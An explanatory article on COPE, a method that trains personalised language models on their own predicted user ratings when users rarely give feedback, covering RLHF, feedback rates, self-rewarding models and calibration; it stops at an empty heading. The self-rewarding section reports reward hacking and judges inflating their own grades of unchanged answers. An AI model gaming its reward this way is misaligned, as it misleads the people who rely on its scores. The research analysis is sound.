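# Self-evaluation as a reward for continually personalised language models, and how it can drift when users rarely give feedback

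## Why would a personal assistant need to grade itself?

A personalised language model is a chat assistant that adapts its answers to each user. Some assistants ask users to write down their preferences. Others are meant to learn those preferences from use, which is difficult because people seldom report whether an answer was any good. One proposed remedy is self-evaluation, in which the model predicts the rating the user would have given and the developer trains the model on that prediction.

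Suppose a user, Ana, makes 51 requests to an assistant over two months. She prefers trains to planes, cooks vegetarian food, and would rather read a plain paragraph than a bulleted list, but she has never told the assistant any of this. She gives a thumbs-down to an itinerary that begins with a 6 a.m. flight and a thumbs-up to a lentil recipe. She doesn't rate the other 49 answers, so the record of ratings is the same for those that pleased her, those she put up with, and the few she ignored and did the job herself.

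Ana's two clicks are explicit feedback, meaning a rating or comment that a user deliberately gives on a response. The two interactions she clicked on are rated interactions, and the other 49 are unrated. The feedback probability, *p*, is the chance that a given interaction gets a rating, which is about 0.04 for Ana.

### Why standard training suits an average user

Developers of chat assistants already train them on human judgements, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes a process in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and human raters choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can assign a score (the reward) to responses no rater has seen. A learning algorithm adjusts the assistant, called the policy in this setup, to make high-reward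 responses more likely.

A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a policy trained hard against it can drift into responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training objective is then to maximise

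E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward, *π* the policy and *π*ref the reference model. The constant *β* sets the price of moving. A large *β* holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one gives the reward a freer hand.

This formula has no term for who is asking. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer bulleted lists and 30% prefer paragraphs. The usual statistical model of such choices sets the difference in reward equal to the log of the odds, so lists earn ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than paragraphs. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*). If the reference model wrote lists and paragraphs equally often and *β* is 0.1, the trained policy writes about 4,800 lists for every paragraph, so the 30% who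 prefer paragraphs almost never get one.

Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), who propose personalising through self-evaluation in *COPE*, write that RLHF produces responses that reflect the "average" of group preferences and may underrepresent minorities, though "majority" would be more exact in their example. How much this matters depends on how much people's tastes differ. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users, each a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, choosing among eight good answers to each prompt. The most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When they instead simulated users by prompting a single reward model with short descriptions of people, the figure was closer to 90%. Both figures come from simulated users, and the gap between them is a reason to be careful with such simulations generally.

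### Keeping preferences in the prompt or in the weights

The simplest way to personalise an assistant is to leave the model unchanged and have software add text about the user before each request. The text may be a profile, such as a note that Ana is vegetarian and prefers trains, or a few passages retrieved from her past conversations because they resemble the new request. Ana could read and correct either one. Cao and colleagues list three drawbacks: the text uses up space in the prompt, retrieval brings up irrelevant passages, and a summary loses detail.

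The alternative is to store preferences in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A developer can update the weights that all users share, or freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each person. A user embedding is even smaller. It consists of a few learned vectors for each user, which the software places before the prompt. These vectors have the same format as the model's internal representations of words but don't correspond to actual words, so Ana could not read hers.

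Zollo and colleagues consider it impractical to gather enough data for every user, or to store a separate copy of the model or even an adapter for each one. Storage is the weaker objection. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studies small models of the kind that run on a user's own device, which has to store only one adapter. COPE trains both user embeddings and shared weights, and each user's embedding has roughly 20,000 numbers, compared with 1.7 billion in the model. The shortage of data is harder to solve, because storing Ana's preferences in less space does not make her give feedback more often.

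The timing of training also matters. Most models are trained before release and then stay fixed. Under continual updating, training continues during use, and each update starts from the parameters the previous one left. In Kongsilp's experiments, a small assistant with a frozen base model attempts thirty tasks a day. At night the software trains its adapter on the attempts that some judge has accepted, along with recent lessons from earlier nights, and the assistant uses the new adapter the next morning. A bad lesson learned on Monday night therefore affects Tuesday's answers, which become candidates for that night's training. A developer who trains before release has time to collect and check ratings first, but continual updating needs a judgement on each day's answers as they arrive, and the obvious person to supply it is the user.

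### How rarely users rate

Users can give feedback. *Constraining Participation* documents thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with text boxes in ChatGPT, and similar features in Claude and Gemini. Few published figures show how often people use such buttons, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The most complete count of how often users give feedback comes from a coding assistant that Google runs for its own engineers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 developers who had each sent it more than ten requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. These developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%, included a rating.

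*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of all messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding the message. The paper gives no measurement period for this figure, which excludes the thumbs that the product also offers. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. This count excludes likes. Many sessions contain several responses, so the rate of dislikes per response is lower. The users had volunteered to share their logs, and the benchmark's test conversations date from January to March 2026.

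None of these figures is a full count of ratings in a general-purpose consumer assistant, so none gives the overall rate at which people rate chatbots. Google's figure includes both thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but only from professional programmers at one company. Still, all three are below 1%. Positive feedback typed into the conversation, such as thanks, is also rare, at 1.25% of user messages in the chat logs used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025).

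To explain why feedback is rare, Nam and colleagues point to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work, and Hong and colleagues note that a rating does almost nothing to advance the task at hand. The ratings that do arrive are not from a random sample of exchanges. Han and colleagues observe that love reactions on Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a corrected spreadsheet formula is less likely to receive one. They also observe that people often use these reactions to close a conversation warmly.

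The simulated users in COPE can illustrate what such rates would mean for one person. Each user has 51 interactions with the assistant during training, three in each of 17 subject areas. If every interaction has the same independent chance *p* of getting a rating, the expected number of ratings is 51*p*. The chance that a user never gives a rating is (1 − *p*)^51, and the expected number of subject areas without a rating is 17(1 − *p*)^3.

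| Feedback probability *p* | Expected ratings per user | Users who never rate | Areas with no rating (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 38 | almost none | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 26 | almost none | 2 |
| 0.25 | 13 | almost none | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 60% | 16.5 |

At *p* = 0.25, thirteen ratings leave about seven areas without a rating. If travel is one of them, the assistant has no direct evidence about trains and planes. At *p* = 0.01, most users give no ratings at all.

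Cao and colleagues tested feedback probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The lowest is about forty times the rate among Google's developers, who gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. At that rate, a developer would take four years to give 13 ratings. The simulated feedback in COPE also gives more information than a click, because each rating includes a numerical score and a written comment on what was right and wrong with the answer.

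Feedback that is sparse for each user can still be plentiful for the provider. COPE has 256 simulated users, so at *p* = 0.25 the shared weights train on about 3,260 ratings, while each user's embedding trains on about 13. At *p* = 0.01 the shared weights would still get about 130. Meta's traffic let Han and colleagues build a training set of a million examples, a tenth of which had received a love reaction. A provider of that size can learn a good deal about what people in general like, but it lacks evidence about Ana in particular.

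### What to do with the unrated exchanges

A developer can discard the unrated interactions, infer a signal from the user's behaviour, or predict the rating that the user did not give.

The one advantage of discarding interactions without feedback is that every reward comes from a person. But at *p* = 0.25 this discards 38 of a user's 51 interactions, and at the feedback rates in deployed products it discards nearly all of them. The remaining interactions are also a skewed sample, because they include only those that moved someone to press a button.

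Behaviour provides more frequent feedback than ratings do. Ana might rephrase her request, complain in her next message, or close the window. Nam and colleagues could read some positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share with a thumb rating. But the same act can mean opposite things. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* explains that users rarely give thanks because they often end a conversation once they are satisfied. Yet in a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant's poor attempt to make amends. A closed window is therefore weak evidence of either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results when they used follow-up messages to improve a model.

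A prediction of the user's reaction, by contrast, is available for every exchange, even when the user did nothing. Han and colleagues already make such predictions for a whole population of users. Their reward model estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart, and they use the estimate as one of the rewards in training. In self-evaluation, the model that wrote the response scores it by predicting how this particular user would rate it. That score is the self-grade. When the developer trains on it in place of a real rating, it is a proxy reward, meaning a training signal that stands in for the user's own judgement. COPE uses real ratings where they exist and self-grades everywhere else.

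If Ana asks for a weekend in Vienna and doesn't rate the itinerary the assistant proposes, the model would predict the score she would probably have given. It would use whatever her two clicks have added to her embedding, along with what the shared weights have learned from other users' ratings about how people grade. Training would then make itineraries with high predicted scores more likely.

Self-grading adds no new information about Ana. It applies the little she has revealed to many more answers, which is useful if the prediction is good and harmful if it is not. Using one model for both jobs can also reinforce its mistakes. If the model has wrongly learned that Ana enjoys flying, it will tend to propose flights and give those proposals high grades, and further training will then entrench the error. Real ratings can correct it, but at *p* = 0.25, an average of 38 of her 51 rewards would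 be self-grades, and at *p* = 0.01 it would usually be 50 or all 51.

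## How does a predicted rating become a training signal?

Training a language model on its own grades began as a way to improve chat assistants for users in general. In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human choices and then freeze it, so it can't improve as the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and reward model. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each out of five against a written rubric. The researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt as a pair, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-graded answer more probable relative to the lower-graded one without a separate reward model. The new model wrote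 and graded the answers for the next round.

Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. The model's grading also improved, mostly before the self-training began. Trained without grading examples, it ranked pairs of answers as human raters did 65.1% of the time. Adding the 1,630 examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered for agreement with human rankings, raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. The average answer also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

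After the initial examples, this method did not train the grading directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by having the same model also compare pairs of its own judgements and train on the ones it chooses. This raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding alone. But the model also began to favour higher scores. After one round of training, it chose the judgement with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. After two rounds, its average grade for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, even though the same untrained model produced those answers throughout and they had not improved.

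Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found another weakness in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold during training. As a model improves, even its worst answer to a prompt becomes decent, so it learns less from each pair. To counter this, they take rejected answers from the original model when those score lower.

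*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds of self-rewarding. However, the reward in this proof is the log of the probability that the model already assigns to an answer, rather than a predicted rating. By the paper's definition, training fails on a prompt if the model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. A model could pass that test on every prompt and still be confidently wrong about what users want, so the theorem gives little reason to expect accurate predictions of Ana's ratings.

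None of these methods judged for a particular user. The rubric in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* awards its fifth point to an answer "impeccably tailored to the user's question", and the same answer to the same question would get the same grade whoever asked. Later methods personalised the judge but kept it separate from the assistant. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025), an external reward model scores how well each response fits a profile that the assistant has inferred, and *P-GenRM* (2026) proposes a dedicated reward model that judges for an individual user. COPE returns to using a single model as both assistant and judge, but has it grade as a given user would and corrects it with that user's real ratings.

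### One cycle of COPE

In each COPE session, every simulated user sends the model one request, the model responds using that user's embedding, and with probability *p* the user gives a score from 0 to 10 and a written comment. COPE then separates the rated interactions from the unrated ones, updates the model and the embeddings, and starts the next session with the new versions. With 256 users and *p* = 0.25, a session produces on average 64 rated responses and 192 unrated ones.

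Before training on the scores, Cao and colleagues compress them into four grades, because they expect real feedback to be coarse. Scores of 0 to 2 become grade 0, 3 to 5 become grade 1, 6 to 8 become grade 2, and 9 or 10 become grade 3. A response that a user scored 6 therefore gives the same training signal as one that the same user scored 8.

Each update combines three objectives. One uses the written comments to fill in the user embedding. Suppose Ana comments on her Vienna itinerary that the restaurants were well chosen but she would rather take the train. Given the request and the response, the model assigns a probability to each successive piece of that comment. Training adjusts Ana's embedding to make the whole comment more probable, which means minimising

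−Σ log π(*f*ₖ | *v*, *x*, *y*, *f*₁ … *f*ₖ₋₁)

where *f*ₖ is the *k*-th token of the comment (a word or part of a word), *v* is Ana's embedding, *x* is her request and *y* is the response. The sum runs over all the tokens in the comment. The model's weights stay frozen for this objective, so the loss can fall only if the embedding changes. Ideally, it comes to hold whatever leads the model to expect a complaint about flights. This objective needs words, and Ana's thumbs-down from earlier, which came without a comment, would give it nothing to train on.

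The training of the self-grade also uses only rated interactions. The model receives the request, its own response, the user's embedding and an instruction to evaluate. It writes a guess at what the user would say about the response and then gives a grade from 0 to 3. Its reward for grading is

*R* = 1 if *ĝ* = *g*, otherwise 0, plus (3 − |*ĝ* − *g*|)/3

where *g* is the user's real grade and *ĝ* is the self-grade. An exact prediction earns 2, and a near miss earns more than a distant one. With a probability of 0.25, the software shows the model the user's actual comment before it grades, so that it can learn how this user's remarks correspond to grades. The objective updates both the embedding and the shared weights. The embedding is supposed to represent what Ana values, while the shared weights learn how to turn a user's values into a grade.

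The remaining objective trains the responses, and this is where the self-grade becomes a proxy reward. Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from Alibaba, first checks whether the response covers what the request asked for. It gives a completeness score *c* of 1 or 0 without considering the user's tastes. The policy's reward is then

*r* = *c* × *g* for a rated response, or *c* × *ĝ* for an unrated one.

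Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a response can't make up for missing content by matching the user's style. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* is stricter, requiring a response to pass five pass/fail checks before it gets any reward. In COPE, the completeness check also makes the reward for an unrated response depend partly on something outside the model. But it doesn't protect against a mistaken self-grade, because a complete itinerary full of flights passes as easily as one with trains.

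| Objective | Interactions used | User embeddings | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the written comment | Rated only | Updated | Frozen |
| Predict the grade | Rated only | Updated | Updated |
| Improve the responses | Rated and unrated | Frozen | Updated |

Under this arrangement, a self-grade can't directly change anyone's embedding. This is sensible, because a response that nobody rated contains no new evidence about a user's taste. But self-grades do change the shared weights, which produce everyone's responses. If the model overrates a response to one user, the resulting update can affect what it writes for the other 255.

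COPE uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for the two objectives that use rewards. In PPO, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes a response more probable if it earns more than the estimate and less probable if it earns less, and it limits the size of each update. COPE has separate critics for grading and responding. It adds the adjustments from all three objectives and applies them in a single step, so that grading and responding both learn from the current model's output.

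Both objectives also include the KL penalty, with the original model as a fixed reference. Cao and colleagues set its weight *β* to 0.01, which is small when rewards run from 0 to 3. According to the formula given earlier, a policy that fully maximised the objective would multiply the odds of a response by e^(1/0.01), or e^100, for each additional grade. COPE should stop far short of that, because it makes only 51 updates to the shared weights, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. These few, small updates probably do more than the penalty to keep the model close to the original.

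### A worked update

Imagine a session in which Ana rates her Vienna itinerary and another user, Ben, asks for a dinner recipe and doesn't rate it.

Ana gives the itinerary 7 out of 10, which becomes grade 2. The model had predicted grade 1, so its reward for grading is 0 for the missed match plus (3 − 1)/3 for being one grade away, or about 0.67. Qwen-Flash marks the itinerary as complete, so the policy receives a reward of 1 × 2 = 2. This second reward doesn't use the self-grade of 1, because a real rating is available. Ana's comment is also used to train her embedding.

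PPO compares the reward with the critic's prediction, so a reward of 2 can encourage or discourage similar itineraries. If the critic predicted 1.4, the reward is 0.6 higher than predicted, and PPO will make the itinerary more probable. The same rating from Ana would make it less probable if the critic had predicted 2.5.

The model gives Ben's recipe a self-grade of 3. The policy receives a reward of 3 if Qwen-Flash judges the recipe complete, or 0 if a key step is missing. The model gets no reward for grading, because there is no real rating to compare with its prediction, and Ben's embedding doesn't change.

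Now suppose Ben privately thought the recipe deserved 4 out of 10, which is grade 1. The policy received a reward of 3 when it should have received 1, and nothing in this session reveals the mistake. Ben's recipe therefore received a larger reward than the itinerary Ana liked. A later rating from Ben may improve the model's future grades, but COPE doesn't correct the reward it has already used.

Errors of this kind are most likely at the start. The embeddings begin as random numbers, and the model produces its first session's self-grades before it has received any ratings. Cao and colleagues claim that self-grades can be useful rewards once a user's earlier feedback has helped to calibrate them. With *p* = 0.25, however, about 24% of users will have given no feedback after five sessions (0.75^5). For those users, the model can rely only on what it has learned about how people in general assign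 grades. The published algorithm uses self-grades from the first session onwards and gives them the same weight whether the user has rated ten responses or none.

### The simulated users

COPE's users come from *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing how well assistants personalise their help with practical tasks. It contains 1,500 user profiles and 111 tasks in 20 areas, such as booking flights, choosing music and setting alarms. The demographic details in the profiles, such as age and ethnicity, come from 1,500 real people in an earlier dataset that covered 75 countries. A language model then invented preferences and past interactions to go with each person's details, so a profile might include a liking for window seats and a favourite restaurant.

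This process favours people whose tastes fit their demographics. Zhao and colleagues instructed the language model to keep preferences consistent with age and cultural background, and they acknowledge that the profiles may inherit the model's cultural and socioeconomic biases. They inspected 100 profiles by hand. An automatic consistency check flagged 11 profiles, but they kept them all. Real users may be harder to predict. If the simulated users follow stereotypes that one language model has already absorbed, another language model will predict their ratings more easily.

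PersonaLens also includes an LLM judge, a language model that scores how well a conversation suits the user. Zhao and colleagues compared its scores with those of three human annotators on 100 conversations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for whether the assistant had completed the task, but only 0.52 for personalisation. COPE uses a different judge, so these results don't measure that judge's accuracy, but they suggest that a model can check more reliably whether an itinerary is complete than whether it suits Ana.

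Cao and colleagues used 256 profiles and the tasks from PersonaLens, but replaced its long conversations with single exchanges. Before the experiment, they generated the users' requests and a rubric for each request, listing what that user would want and how many points each item is worth. Qwen-Flash simulates the user by checking the response against the rubric, adding up the points and commenting on which items the response met or missed. Because the rubric is fixed, the simulated user's standards don't change halfway through, so its ratings are probably more consistent than a person's would be.

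Each user has four tasks in each of 17 areas. The three used for training cover all of the user's preferences in that area. The fourth, used for testing, is a new task that involves only those preferences. A good result therefore shows that the assistant can apply what it has had a chance to learn to a new request, but not that it can guess Ana's taste in hotels from her taste in food.

The feedback is also simpler than in real products because each simulated user gives it with the same probability *p*, however good or bad the response is. The rated interactions are therefore a random sample of all interactions, and COPE never had to predict ratings for the kinds of response that people tend not to rate.

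The assistant was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model by current standards. Some evidence from outside personalisation suggests that a model of this size can provide useful rewards for itself. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgements as from those of models with up to 30 billion, on four benchmarks that included medical and research questions. However, the judge in those tests didn't have to work out a particular person's tastes.

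### How much the responses improved

Cao and colleagues measure success on the original scale of 0 to 10. They multiply each test response's personalisation score by its completeness score, which is either 0 or 1, and average the results. The untrained model scores 2.36. COPE reaches 4.58 when users rate a quarter of their interactions, and 4.74 when they rate three quarters.

Several comparison methods leave the model unchanged and add text to the prompt. One retrieves the six most relevant past interactions, and another has Qwen-Flash summarise the user's history as a profile. The comparison method closest to COPE is T-PAP, which combines such a profile with training. It uses COPE's objectives for grading and responding, including the self-grades for unrated interactions, but has no user embeddings and so doesn't train on predicting comments.

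| Method | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Best retrieval method, no training | 3.15 | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| Written profile, no training | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| T-PAP (written profile, with training) | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| T-PAP with retrieval | 4.76 | 4.83 | 4.98 |
| COPE with retrieval | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

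Training adds 0.88 to the written profile's score at *p* = 0.25. Replacing the profile with an embedding adds less, with gains of 0.13, 0.22 and 0.05 for the three feedback probabilities. The standard deviations across three runs range from 0.01 to 0.06, so the gain at *p* = 0.75 is doubtful. The gain is more convincing when both methods also use retrieval, where COPE leads by 0.32 to 0.40. The authors suggest that a written profile repeats much of what the retrieved interactions already contain, while an embedding adds something different. Retrieval also improves COPE by at least 0.50 in every setting, so after 51 updates the history still held a good deal of useful information that the trained model wasn't using.

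Since T-PAP and COPE both train on self-grades, the comparison between them is a test of the embeddings. It can't show whether self-grading works.

Most of the improvement comes from responses meeting more of the preferences in the rubrics, rather than from the outside completeness check. At *p* = 0.25, the proportion of complete responses rises from 78% to 98%, while the average personalisation score rises from 2.69 to 4.62. If every response from the original model had been complete but no better suited to the user, the combined score could have risen only from 2.36 to 2.69, a small part of the actual gain of 2.22. Completeness rose quickly during the first 20 sessions and then levelled off, while personalisation improved more gradually.

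The embeddings seem to hold recognisable information about users. When Cao and colleagues grouped them by similarity, two neighbouring clusters both contained people with high incomes who preferred travelling in business or first class. One cluster leaned towards electronic music and competitive gaming, the other towards classical music and chess. These clusters are an example chosen from a larger map, and the language model may have introduced this sort of demographic pattern into the profiles itself.

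COPE also improved larger models. At *p* = 0.5, it raised Qwen3-4B from 3.17 to 5.26, Qwen3-8B from 3.60 to 5.49, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 3.20 to 5.16. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.69, higher than any of these larger models without training. The Llama result is useful because Llama comes from a different developer. Qwen-Flash acts as both the simulated user and the completeness checker, so Qwen models might score well simply because they suit a Qwen judge.

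Another evaluation addressed the same worry by using DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. All the scores fell, but COPE still came first with 4.23, compared with 4.06 for T-PAP and 2.16 for the original model. A human annotator who didn't see the rubrics also preferred COPE's responses to T-PAP's more often than not. But both simulators judged responses against rubrics that a model had written from the users' profiles. Even with retrieval, the best average is a little over half of the available points.

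### What the ablations leave out

An ablation removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. In Cao and colleagues' ablation at *p* = 0.5, the full method scores 4.69. Removing the objective that predicts written comments lowers the score to 4.57, and also removing the training of the self-grade lowers it to 3.36.

The small drop from 4.69 to 4.57 is encouraging for products that collect ratings without comments. But comments may still have helped in the run that scored 4.57, because the method for training the self-grade includes the user's comment in a fraction of its examples.

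The larger drop, from 4.57 to 3.36, does not isolate the effect of self-grading, because that run changed several things at once. It removed two training objectives, of which the paper describes training the self-grade as the more important. Only those two objectives update the user embeddings, so without them the embeddings keep their random starting values and the model has no learned record of what each user likes. The run also lost the proxy rewards, so the policy trained only on the half of the interactions that users had rated. The drop could come from the missing preferences, the missing rewards, or both.

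Even this reduced version beat the original model by 1.00, more than 40% of COPE's total improvement at that feedback probability. The random embeddings could at most have served as identifiers that helped the shared weights distinguish users. More likely, the model learned to write complete responses that suited the simulated users as a group. A good part of COPE's improvement may therefore have little to do with information about the individual user.

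Another set of ablations changed which parameters each objective could update. The score was 4.53 when self-grade training updated only the embeddings, and 4.49 when it updated only the shared weights and left the embeddings to learn from comments alone. Both are fairly close to 4.69, which suggests that either kind of update can provide much of the benefit. Letting the comments change the shared weights lowered the score more, to 4.18, and letting the policy's rewards change the embeddings lowered it to 4.45. All of these runs kept the proxy rewards, so they don't show what the proxy rewards contribute.

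The results at different feedback probabilities don't settle the matter either. COPE loses only 0.16 when the share of rated interactions falls from 75% to 25%. This could be because self-grades are good substitutes for the missing ratings, or because 64 real ratings per session are enough to train the shared weights, in which case the other 192 rewards might hardly matter. Either explanation could hold for 256 simulated users at *p* = 0.25 and still fail at the feedback rates in real products, where a session of this size would usually bring one or two ratings at most.

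An experiment could separate these explanations by training the embeddings and the self-grade exactly as COPE does, but rewarding the policy only for responses that users had rated. Cao and colleagues report no such experiment. At *p* = 0.5, a score near 4.69 would mean that the proxy rewards add almost nothing, and that learning to predict ratings helps mainly by teaching the embeddings what each user likes. A score closer to 3.36 would mean that the proxy rewards account for most of the difference.

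## How is the self-grade fitted to a user's real ratings?

A proxy reward can help Ana only if the model's self-grades resemble the ratings she would have given. Cao and colleagues use the real ratings they have to train the model to grade this way, which they call calibration. Researchers use "calibration" for several properties, and a grader can have one without the others.

### What calibration can mean

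Suppose Ana likes five of ten answers and dislikes the other five. A grader assigns each answer a probability that she likes it. The table shows three possible graders.

| Probability for the five she likes | Probability for the five she dislikes | Correct ranking? | Correct average (0.5)? | Do the probabilities come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | No, 0.85 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | No, reversed | Yes | No |
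| 0.5 | 0.5 | No, all tied | Yes | Yes |

The grader in the top row always ranks a better answer above a worse one, but its probabilities are far too high. The grader in the middle row is wrong about every answer, and its average is right only because the errors cancel out. The grader that always gives 0.5 is strictly calibrated, since Ana likes half of the answers it gives 0.5, but it is useless for choosing between them. A grader that is calibrated at every level must have the correct average, but it may not rank answers usefully.

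Confidence estimates from real models can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They measured ranking by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Using the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as the confidence estimate gave the best ranking, at 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state had a calibration error of only 0.10, but its ranking was barely better than guessing, at 0.55.

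Some researchers use "calibration" to mean matching the average. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. The study adjusted their scores with isotonic regression, which fits a mapping from judge scores to expert scores that never reverses the judge's order. This made the average gap between judges and experts zero by construction. But the mapping raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores ended up closer together. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar mapping that can also account for response length, because LLM judges often favour long responses. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats the scores as ordered categories rather than exact quantities. All these methods leave the judge unchanged.

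For training a policy, the ranking of responses usually matters most. If the model overrates every response by 0.4, COPE's critic learns to predict the excess, and the policy learns much the same things as it would without the excess. Responses with real ratings don't get the extra 0.4, which adds some noise. But if the model overrates only itineraries with flights, the policy will learn to propose flights.

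### The grade that earns the most reward

COPE's reward for grading does not directly target any of these properties. For a self-grade *ĝ* and a real grade *g*, the reward is (3 − |*ĝ* − *g*|)/3, plus 1 if the grades match exactly. Cao and colleagues added the distance term because exact matches are rare early in training and would give the model too little to learn from. The model must output a single grade, with no way to indicate uncertainty.

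This matters when a user might either like or dislike a response. Suppose Ana's new itinerary has excellent restaurants and a short flight. The model assigns a 40% chance to grade 0 (she rejects it because of the flight), 0% to grade 1, 25% to grade 2 and 35% to grade 3. Cao and colleagues don't work through a case like this, but the expected rewards follow from their formula.

| Self-grade | Chance of an exact match | Expected distance from Ana's grade | Expected reward |
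|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 0.867 |

A self-grade of 0 gets the highest expected reward, 0.40 + (3 − 1.55)/3 = 0.883, even though Ana's expected grade is 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.55, about halfway up the scale. The exact-match term is highest at her most likely grade, 0, and the distance term is highest at her median grade, 2. Neither is highest at the mean, which the policy must be trained on to raise Ana's average rating.

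If this complete itinerary went unrated, the policy would receive a reward of 0, the same as for one with half the trip missing. For a second itinerary with the probabilities reversed, grades 0 to 3 have chances of 0.35, 0.25, 0 and 0.40. Ana's expected grade is 1.45, and the self-grade that earns the most is 3. The policy would therefore receive a reward of 3 for the second itinerary, even though it is slightly worse than the first, which earns 0.

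These probabilities are a worst case. When the likely grades cluster around one value, the most likely grade, the median and the mean are close together, and a single self-grade loses little. COPE's simulated users also rate by adding up rubric points, so they probably produce fewer all-or-nothing ratings than people with firm dislikes would.

The formula also shows only where training leads if it runs long enough. The difference between 0.883 and 0.867 is small, and 51 updates may not move the grader to the grade with the highest reward. If the model produced each grade in proportion to its estimated probability, its self-grades for Ana's itinerary would be noisy but correct on average, with a mean of 1.55. COPE's reward instead pushes the model towards giving the same grade every time.

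### Reading the comment before grading

In a quarter of the grading examples, COPE shows the model the user's comment before it grades, which Cao and colleagues call teacher forcing. The term usually means training a model to continue from the correct earlier words of a text instead of from its own guesses. In the other examples, the model has to guess the comment before it grades, as it does for every unrated response.

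Grading is much easier with the comment. If Ana has written that she would rather have taken the train, the model only has to learn how much such a complaint lowers her grade. Without the comment, it must also predict from her embedding that she will object to the flight. Seeing some comments lets the model learn to convert opinions into grades before it can predict the opinions reliably. At *p* = 0.25, the model would see the comment for about three of a user's 13 or so ratings and have to predict it for the other ten.

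Accuracy during training can therefore be misleading. Suppose the model predicts the exact grade 90% of the time with the comment and 50% of the time without it. Its accuracy across all the training examples would be 60%, but its expected accuracy on unrated responses, which have no comment, would be only 50%, so a fair test has to hide the comment. Cao and colleagues describe two such examples from their test tasks. In one, the assistant recommended merchandise from the football club San Lorenzo to a supporter of Universidad de Chile. The model recognised the conflict and gave the lowest grade, as the simulated user had. Both examples they chose are successes, so they illustrate how the grading should work without showing how often it succeeds.

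Comments also hide the weakness in the reward formula. A model that has read Ana's complaint can be nearly certain of her grade, which makes the most likely grade and the expected grade almost the same. The model is less certain about unrated responses, so the two grades are more likely to differ.

Cao and colleagues don't report how COPE performs without teacher forcing. They raised the share of examples with a visible comment to half in their evaluation with DeepSeek-V3, but they also changed the simulated user, so a comparison with the main results can't isolate the effect of the higher share.

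### Rewarding accurate probabilities

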